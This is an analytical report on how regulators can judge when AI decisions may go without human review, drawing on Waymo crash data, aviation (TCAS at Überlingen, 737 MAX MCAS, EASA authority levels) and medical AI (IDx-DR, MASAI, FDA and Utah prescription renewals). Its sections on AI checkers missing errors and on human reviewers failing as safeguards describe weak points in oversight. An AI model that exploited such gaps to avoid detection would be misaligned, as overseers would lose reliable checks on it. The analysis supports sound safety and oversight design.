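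Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, average American drivers would injure about 200 people over the same distance but kill only about three. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the cars' death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. That would suggest the cars were no deadlier than human drivers, but not that they were safer.

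In fact, people have died in such crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but death rates for human driving also include crashes that most of the drivers involved did not cause. Counting that death raises the bound to about 1.8 per 100 million miles.

Deaths need to be counted separately from injuries. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a system can avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. A test planned for 435 million miles could allow one death and still show a death rate below the human average. If Waymo's cars also cause 82 percent fewer deaths, they would have about a four in five chance of passing.

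The national average is also a poor comparison for a service that drives mainly in cities, since it includes fast rural roads. Waymo's record on city streets is likewise weak evidence about other conditions.

Two features of driving make this record possible, and many AI decisions lack them. First, fatal crashes are relatively frequent. At the human average, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour is involved in a death about once in 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the aviation limit for one catastrophic failure. Second, crashes are hard to miss, so Waymo doesn't need an expert to examine each trip for errors. Two million prescription renewals provide much less evidence about a service's safety if nobody finds out which patients the service harmed.

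The evidence also came from putting the cars on public roads. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society might set a less demanding target when a system is first used, but they want people to treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk rather than claim that tests have already shown the system is safe enough.

### When the patients or the model change

A measured error rate applies to one version of a system under the test conditions. EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in how people use them, in the quality of their data and in the model itself. Engineers call a gradual change in the incoming data *drift*.

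Suppose a renewal system errs in 5 percent of cases involving kidney disease and 0.1 percent of others. If 2 percent of its patients have kidney disease, its overall error rate is about 0.2 percent. If a hospital starts referring its kidney patients to the system and their share rises to 10 percent, the overall rate roughly triples to 0.59 percent, even though the software is the same.

A system that passed its test may also give outdated advice if guidelines later change. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used one AI model to check another's answers against European guidelines for treating heart disease. Of the 606 claims the checker flagged as wrong, 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

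Frequent updates limit how much evidence experts can gather about each version of a model. If a provider replaces its model every month and experts check 10,000 of each version's decisions without finding an error, they can show that each version's error rate is below 0.03 percent. To show a rate below one in a million at that pace, they would have to check the same version for 25 years. They can combine evidence from several versions only by assuming that no update made the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

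A provider can rerun old test cases and watch for changes in the mix of patients to detect when the old error rate may no longer apply. But it needs new expert judgements to measure the new rate.

### Errors that occur together

The 3/n bound also assumes that errors are independent. But a model may misread one clinic's record format and get many of that clinic's cases wrong. An audit of 3,000 cases from only a few clinics could easily miss the fault.

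A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)·r

where m is the number of cases from each clinic and r measures how strongly errors at the same clinic go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If auditors take 30 cases from each of 100 clinics and r is 0.1, their 3,000 cases are worth only about 770 independent ones. Without any errors, they can show a rate below about 0.4 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent they might have expected.

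The average error rate also understates the harm when errors share a cause. A hospital can probably treat one patient a day who received the wrong dose. If a faulty update causes a year's worth of those errors in one morning, some patients may die waiting for treatment. Errors in a lower severity class may therefore be catastrophic when many happen at once, so a regulator should also ask how many people one fault can reach before someone stops the system.

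### AI systems as checkers

AI checkers could make up for the shortage of expert time, since they can examine every decision at little cost. In the study by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the claims in each answer with passages from the guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 claims that the smaller model had flagged, and a physician confirmed the errors they found. Fewer than half of the flagged claims (284) were real errors, while 235 were false alarms and the other 87 followed a different source or version of the guidelines.

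The researchers then had GPT-5.4 judge the flagged claims. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, or 82 percent, but also upheld 113 of the 235 false alarms, or 48 percent. Masimov and colleagues call GPT-5.4 an independent judge because it was a different model from the first checker, but it had written the answers itself and judged the claims using the same passages as the first checker. The 82 percent covers only errors that the first checker had already found.

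To see what the first checker had missed, the physician reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 out of 14,274. Since the checker found 284 errors, this implies that it caught about 39 percent of them all. The sample was small, so the true figure could be from about 23 to 75 percent.

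After the system rewrote the flagged claims, Masimov and colleagues found genuine errors in 1.7 percent of final answers. That figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging. If 3.2 percent of accepted claims are wrong, about one in five answers with seven accepted claims contains an error the checker missed. Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged at the end.

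A single run of the check caught between 36 and 41 percent of the known errors, and three runs together caught between 71 and 80 percent. But the researchers knew only of errors that at least one run had flagged, so the calculation leaves out any that the checker could never detect. The runs also appear to have started from separately written answers, so a given error may not have occurred in all of them.

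Such blind spots limit what extra checkers can achieve. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If they miss them independently, 4 percent get past both. If half of the errors each one misses are undetectable by any similar checker, and they miss the rest independently, about 11 percent get past both. Adding more similar checkers cannot reduce this below 10 percent. Catalini and colleagues warn about this danger. Better models than GPT-4.1-mini will probably catch more errors, but not those caused by information missing from the record.

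AI checkers are more useful for choosing cases for people to examine. In the physician's review, three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 that it also accepted. An auditor who starts with the disputed cases will find errors faster, but she still needs a random sample to estimate how many remain.

### What testing can cover, and what a reviewer adds

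Suppose experts audit 1,000 of a service's decisions each month and find no errors of a given severity. They can show that the rate of such errors is below one in 1,000 after three months and below one in 10,000 after two and a half years. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 250 years. Testing and sampling can therefore show that the equivalents of minor failures and many major ones, such as a late refill or a side effect that a doctor can treat, are rare enough. They can do the same for errors that kill or seriously injure a patient only if the service is very large, its failures are easy to see and its model stays the same for long enough. They cannot show in advance that a catastrophe affecting many people at once is rare enough.

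Adding a human reviewer narrows this gap but does not close it. If tests have shown that fatal errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of them lowers that limit to one in 25,000. To lower it to one in a million, she would have to catch at least 99 percent. To be 95 percent confident that she does, her employer would have to plant about 300 such errors and see her catch every one. The clinicians in the knee experiment missed about a third of the AI's errors, and people tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare. EASA also says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

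Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite a British guideline for nuclear plants under which assessors could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A plant that must be safer than that needs separate safety mechanisms too, just as an aircraft has backup systems and pilots.

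A prescription service could have a simple rule, outside the AI's control, that blocks a renewal if the patient has no recent kidney test. If the AI makes a fatal error in one case in 10,000 and the rule independently stops 99 percent of those errors, a fatal error gets through in one case in a million. An inspector can read the rule line by line and test it on every kind of record. A physician who orders the missing test provides a similar safeguard. If a drug has no such safeguard and a single mistake could kill, the regulator has no good evidence for allowing autonomous renewals. A physician's approval based on the same record would not provide that evidence.

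## How aviation divides authority between pilots and automation

Pilots are one of the safeguards that allow an aircraft's software to be imperfect, but aviation law doesn't always give them final authority. A large airliner must have two pilots, yet if its collision-avoidance system commands a climb, they must obey at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. Regulators have divided authority between pilots and automation one function at a time, often after an accident.

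### Two pilots or one

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The autopilot does most of the flying during the cruise, so manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep while the other stays at the controls. Two pilots could then fly some long routes that now need three or four.

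EASA commissioned researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit throughout. They reviewed earlier studies, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran two simulator experiments in which one pilot rested for up to 150 minutes. They then examined what the second pilot contributes in each situation a crew might face, from a radio call to a fire.

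A second pilot can notice when the other falls ill. In an earlier simulation, this took about 90 seconds on average. Existing sensors are less accurate, particularly when someone is only partly incapacitated. A colleague can see that a pilot is sweating and ask whether he is all right. Software that looks for illogical commands would detect nothing for much of the cruise, because even a healthy pilot gives hardly any commands then.

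Waking the second pilot doesn't immediately restore a crew of two, because people can be slow and confused for up to 35 minutes after waking. The proposed procedure therefore made the woken pilot wait before resuming duties. Most participants in one experiment found this requirement hard to follow, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic in an emergency. The pilot flying alone also can't leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots need to do about every two hours on average.

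The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In the simulator, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went unnoticed until the resting pilot returned. But crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, though the experiment had few participants.

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" when one pilot flies alone during the cruise. They couldn't assess the systems that would support the lone pilot because the manufacturers had not given them the details. The burden of proof was on those who wanted to remove a pilot, so the missing evidence counted against the proposal even though the study did not show that flying alone was dangerous.

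EASA reached the same conclusion about operating a whole flight with one pilot in today's cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). It had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). The two-pilot rule therefore still stands. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), whose members have jobs at stake, argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety, which is a stronger claim than the study makes.

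A regulator could examine human review of AI decisions in the same way. Before letting a prescription service drop its physicians, the regulator could list what they actually do, such as noticing an implausible answer or ordering a kidney test, and ask the company to show what will replace them in each task.

In the United States, the FAA recently ended an exception to the two-pilot requirement for some small jets. For 40 years it had let a single pilot with special training fly certain Cessna Citations that normally require two. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA found that these jets had twice the accident rate when flown by one pilot (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). That doesn't prove that a second pilot would have prevented the extra accidents, because people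 who fly alone may have less experience or make riskier trips. But the FAA also found that some of the required training was improper and some existed only in falsified records, and it refused or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers.

### Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first warns the crew and then, if necessary, commands them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

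On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, and he noticed the danger late. The table is based on the account in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

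| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend; at about this time, TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent to Zurich |
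| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The BFU identified the immediate causes as the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it instead of the contrary TCAS command. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules, both those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, and the national rules and manuals based on them. The BFU also criticised the Swiss air traffic service for years of letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

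Since 2003, ICAO procedures have required pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report the command, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over. European law now gives TCAS commands the same priority.

The rule gives TCAS priority partly because pilots have no time to verify its instructions. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute, in the dark, to choose between opposite instructions. TCAS also had better information, since it measured the other aircraft's position directly, while the controller relied on a slower radar picture and was handling other traffic.

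The other reason is coordination. If one crew obeys TCAS and the other uses its own judgement, both aircraft may go the same way, as they did over Überlingen. Even a crew that is usually right about where to go can therefore make a collision more likely by not following TCAS. On some newer aircraft, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilots intervene. Rutten and colleagues assumed that any airliner with only one pilot on duty would need this function.

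This precedent is narrow because TCAS does one job and follows fixed rules that engineers can test against recorded and simulated encounters. Unlike a pilot responding to a TCAS alert, a physician considering a prescription renewal usually has hours to decide, can look up facts that the software lacks, and doesn't affect anyone else's renewal by disagreeing with the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

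Aircraft safety assessments also account for how pilots will respond when software goes wrong. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed larger engines farther forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

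MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilot could correct this with a switch on the control column, but a few seconds later MCAS would push the nose down again.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software during normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have prevented the company from relying on one sensor.

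Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that these tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser without the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real failure, the same fault also shook the control column, which is a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots in the tests therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, and had described the result as catastrophic.

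On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the copilot, who lost control. All 189 people on board died. The evening before, a different crew, joined by a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

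The FAA responded by reminding pilots of that procedure. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis in December 2018 that without a software fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly within ten seconds. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew did cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The NTSB thought the crew had made matters worse by leaving the engines at take-off power, but a safety case must allow for the mistakes that trained crews make under stress.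 One of the three crews that faced the fault survived it, a far smaller share than Boeing's rating required.

Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, but wrong. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots must also practise for such failures in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing design, and to consider how several failures might combine.

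Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard without testing them under the conditions in which they would have to act. AI providers could easily make the same mistake with human reviewers. A provider that relies on reviewers to make its service safe should first plant errors in their normal workload and measure how many they catch.

The planted errors must also appear in the circumstances that would produce them. If the AI would renew the wrong drug because a kidney test is missing from the record, the reviewer should see the same incomplete record. Showing her the kidney result alongside the bad recommendation would repeat Boeing's mistake of simulating a failure's effect without its cause.

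### When the pilot cannot act

Autopilots have been able to land airliners in thick fog for decades. In the worst visibility, the autopilot must fly the approach because pilots would see the runway too late to land by hand. The pilots watch the instruments and abandon the landing if something fails.

Emergency automatic landing goes further, because it is designed for when nobody on board can fly. The FAA first approved such a system, Garmin's Autoland, for a small propeller aircraft in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport after comparing runways, weather and fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off with the autopilot disconnect button.

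Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started automatically, sent controllers an automated message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator later said the message was wrong. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and could have flown the aircraft, but they chose to leave the system in control and supervise it because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains.

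One success provides almost no evidence about how often the system fails. But the standard for such a system can be lower than for an ordinary autopilot, because the alternative is so bad. Suppose when the only pilot loses consciousness and a passenger has to take over, 90 percent of flights would crash. A system that failed in 10 percent of landings would prevent eight of every nine crashes. The same failure rate would be unacceptable if the system often took control from healthy pilots, so regulators also need to know how often it starts by mistake and whether a pilot can stop it.

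The argument applies to AI decisions only when no competent person is available. It is stronger for a patient who would otherwise go without her medicine for weeks than for one whose physician could answer that afternoon.

### EASA's levels of authority

Learned models could take on more of these functions, and EASA has developed a scale of how much authority they have. The table shows the scale from EASA's 2024 concept paper, plus the lowest level from its September 2026 summary for aviation authorities.

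| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information that doesn't feed into a decision | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Improves the information a person uses | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person and can decide and act automatically | Directs and oversees the AI, and can override it at any time |
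| 2B | Collaborates with a person and can decide and act automatically | As at level 2A |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors from a distance as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Takes no part |

Ryan describes a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It would probably belong at level 1B, and its developer says the pilot remains the decision-maker. At levels 1 and 2, the person remains accountable for the operation. EASA says regulators will have to reconsider who is accountable at level 3. Its guidance for that level is still a draft, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

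The scale can also describe AI decisions outside aviation. A system is at level 1 if a physician approves each renewal, and at level 2 if it issues renewals itself while she follows each one closely enough to stop it. When people only audit a sample afterwards, the system is at level 3, even if the company says a doctor is overseeing the service, because most renewals go out without anyone able to intervene.

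How reliable the AI must be depends on more than whether a person has authority over it. EASA will not at first accept models that learn from labelled examples in functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, which need the two highest levels of software assurance. This limit applies even at level 1, where the pilot makes every decision, and it is stricter for models that learn without labels. EASA plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

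Under EASA's approach, the evidence required for an AI tool also depends on how people check its work. The tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on an output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool needs approval to a standard that reflects the risk. A physician who works only from the software's own record would not count as an independent check. EASA advises authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which Boeing judged poorly when it assessed MCAS.

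### How far the comparison reaches

Aviation's rules depend on institutions that most uses of AI lack. Airline pilots qualify on a specific type of aircraft and must regularly show in a simulator that they can handle its failures. A physician, by contrast, may start approving AI recommendations after a short introduction to the software, and her employer may never test whether she notices its mistakes.

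Failures are also more likely to be discovered in aviation. European law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report specified safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Aircraft carry flight recorders, which let the BFU reconstruct the last minute before the collision over Überlingen second by second. By law, the BFU investigated only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. When a patient has a stroke months after a faulty prescription renewal, there is no comparable record, and in most places no independent body would investigate.

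Investigators' findings are easier to act on in aviation because two companies, Airbus and Boeing, build most large airliners. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of its second crash, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. AI systems, by contrast, come from many providers, which may update them every few weeks, and each deployer can set them up differently. A regulator may not know who is using the version that failed.

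These institutions can still act too slowly. After the Lion Air crash, investigators had the flight data and already suspected MCAS, but the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months, until the second crash. The year before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS, but ICAO didn't change its rules until after Überlingen. A sector without mandatory reporting would probably take even longer to learn from its failures, so a regulator should make sure it will hear about them before giving AI the kind of authority TCAS has.

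## How medicine decides which AI outputs need a clinician

Medicine has let a few AI systems work without a clinician and has tested others in trials larger than any experiment with pilots, though it has nothing like aviation's flight recorders. How much review these systems need has depended mainly on whether anyone could determine the right answer without relying on the AI or the reviewer.

### Diabetic eye screening

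In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. An assistant in a family doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

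For the main study, reported in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. To establish the right answers, professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the retina, and an independent centre graded them. The software did not receive these additional images or scans.

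The researchers had set two targets in advance. The system's *sensitivity*, the share of people with more than mild disease that it detects, had to exceed 85 percent. Its *specificity*, the share of everyone else that it clears, had to exceed 82.5 percent. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them (87.4 percent). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5 percent).

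The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82 to 91 percent, so the true figure could have been below the target. A regulator that wants to be confident a system meets a target should require the lower end of the interval to meet it.

The system missed 25 people, about one in eight of those with the disease. The FDA could accept this partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the patient should have another test in a year. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. Many people with diabetes also never have the examination that the AI replaces. In a trial with 164 young patients, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered an AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist. If those rates held for 100 people with the disease, a system with 87 percent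 sensitivity would find 87 of them, while referral to a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22.

The authorisation also excludes patients for whom a missed case would be more dangerous or the photographs harder to interpret, so they need a clinician regardless of the software's confidence. It covers adults aged 22 or older who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only one model of camera. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, people who have had certain eye treatments, and pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly.

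The FDA has since cleared at least two more autonomous systems for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own if it finds nothing abnormal. But most medical AI still advises a clinician, who makes the decision.

### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists have traditionally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

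The results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity…*

| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
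| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have caused illness. The researchers therefore made *interval cancers* their main measure. These are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one, so they include the ones that screening missed.

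The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did so, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm, and later screening rounds should help to show which.

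MASAI is good evidence for removing the second radiologist from most readings, but it provides little evidence about removing the first, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in Stockholm, where two radiologists and an AI system each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. The cases the AI flagged included 246 cancers, and those the two radiologists flagged included 250. But radiologists discussed every flagged case before deciding whether to recall the woman, so the AI only selected cases for them to discuss.

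The savings also depend on how many radiologists a country normally uses to read each mammogram. In the United States, it is usually one, so a hospital that adopted MASAI's rule would have no second reading to eliminate.

### The FDA's plan for generative AI

IDx-DR answers one question about one kind of image, but a chatbot that uses a language model can receive almost any question, in any words, and no trial can cover every conversation. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to adopt the ideas it discusses. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public, who had until 19 October to reply.

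*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies for FDA review, quotes and explains much of the FDA's paper. The FDA would rate each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions give information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. More independent ones tell someone what to do, then act under a clinician's supervision, and finally act alone. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

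The two can conflict. A system that only advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, because bad advice could kill her. Among systems that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction would still count as an instruction if "talk to your doctor" were added to it. The FDA might also rank a function higher if patients use it directly, since they are less able than clinicians to notice a mistake.

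On this scale, an autonomous prescription renewal has the highest level of independence, but where it falls for harm depends on the drug, so a single rule could not suit everything a service prescribes.

### Testing an AI system like a doctor

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering "a competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians qualify. Medical students qualify without being tested on every patient they might meet. Similarly, a company would first run its device through a large number of test cases outside the clinic. It would have to test the finished product, since instructions and safeguards added to a language model can change how the model behaves.

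The paper lists ten abilities to test. Three concern safety: recognising an emergency, staying within the device's permitted scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and calculating a dose for someone with weak kidneys. Two concern whether the device performs consistently when someone rephrases a question and equally well across patient groups. The last, for systems that carry out tasks, includes waiting for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. Excessive caution also counts as a failure, so a device that sent everyone to hospital would not pass.

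The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The table lists five ways the paper describes of doing this, from least to most rigorous, with an example of how each might work for prescription renewals.

| Clinical confirmation | How a renewal service might use it |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The AI decides old cases, and experts compare its decisions with the records |
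| Shadow deployment | The AI decides current cases, but nobody sees or acts on its answers until afterwards |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients, including one who forgets to mention a new drug |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the AI's decisions on real cases, perhaps without knowing that an AI made them |
| Prospective study | Patients use the service while researchers follow what happens to them |

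Shadow deployment is particularly useful for deciding how much review a system needs. The physicians don't see the AI's answer, so they cannot simply agree with it, and the service can compare two independent decisions about the same patient.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. When a question has no single right answer, the agency might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards could lead to different decisions. A busy clinician may renew a drug without looking at the latest blood test, but a panel with time to discuss the case would probably ask for it. A device that matches the median clinician may repeat such omissions for many more patients.

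### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

After a device is released, the FDA might have the company repeat the original tests, watch for changes in the patients or the device, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. Updates are a particular concern because the company that makes a device may not control the language model inside it. If the model's supplier changed it, the device maker's test results would be for a version no longer in use.

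The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. Suppose a renewal service with a true error rate of 0.9 percent passes a test of 300 cases without an error, which would happen about 7 percent of the time. If the service then makes 10,000 decisions a month and clinicians examine 1,000 of them, they can expect to find nine errors in the first month. By then, about 90 patients will have received a wrong decision. A test of 3,000 cases before release would have found about 27 errors and almost certainly prevented the release.

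An earlier release results in those 90 errors. They may be acceptable for an acne cream, because the harm is small and someone can correct it, but they are not acceptable for a blood thinner. The harm also grows if the clinicians miss errors or the FDA is slow to act on their reports.

Innolitics strongly supports less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a device in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring also catches problems that nobody predicted. The point about unpredicted problems is sound, but it is a better reason to add monitoring than to test less. Innolitics also sells the engineering and regulatory work that such devices need. The review that Konrad and colleagues cite found that few companies have planned this kind of monitoring.

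Doctors' organisations have focused on who is responsible for the devices, but the American Medical Association also has a policy that physicians should direct clinical AI. That policy is hard to reconcile with devices that act alone, which are at the far end of the FDA's independence axis.

The FDA has been more cautious in practice. In December 2025, it cleared a device from the company UpDoc in which, according to Innolitics, a language model holds a conversation while a fixed protocol and a supervising clinician govern the treatment. But according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, where a state office is testing a more independent system.

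### How Utah's staged release works

The original agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, not just 10 percent of cases as Fierce Healthcare reported. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

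The agreement counted the 250 patients across all drugs together. With about 190 drugs on the list, that averages 1.3 patients per drug, so the company could have left the first phase without a single case involving many of them. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah office's FAQ. The office must still approve the move.

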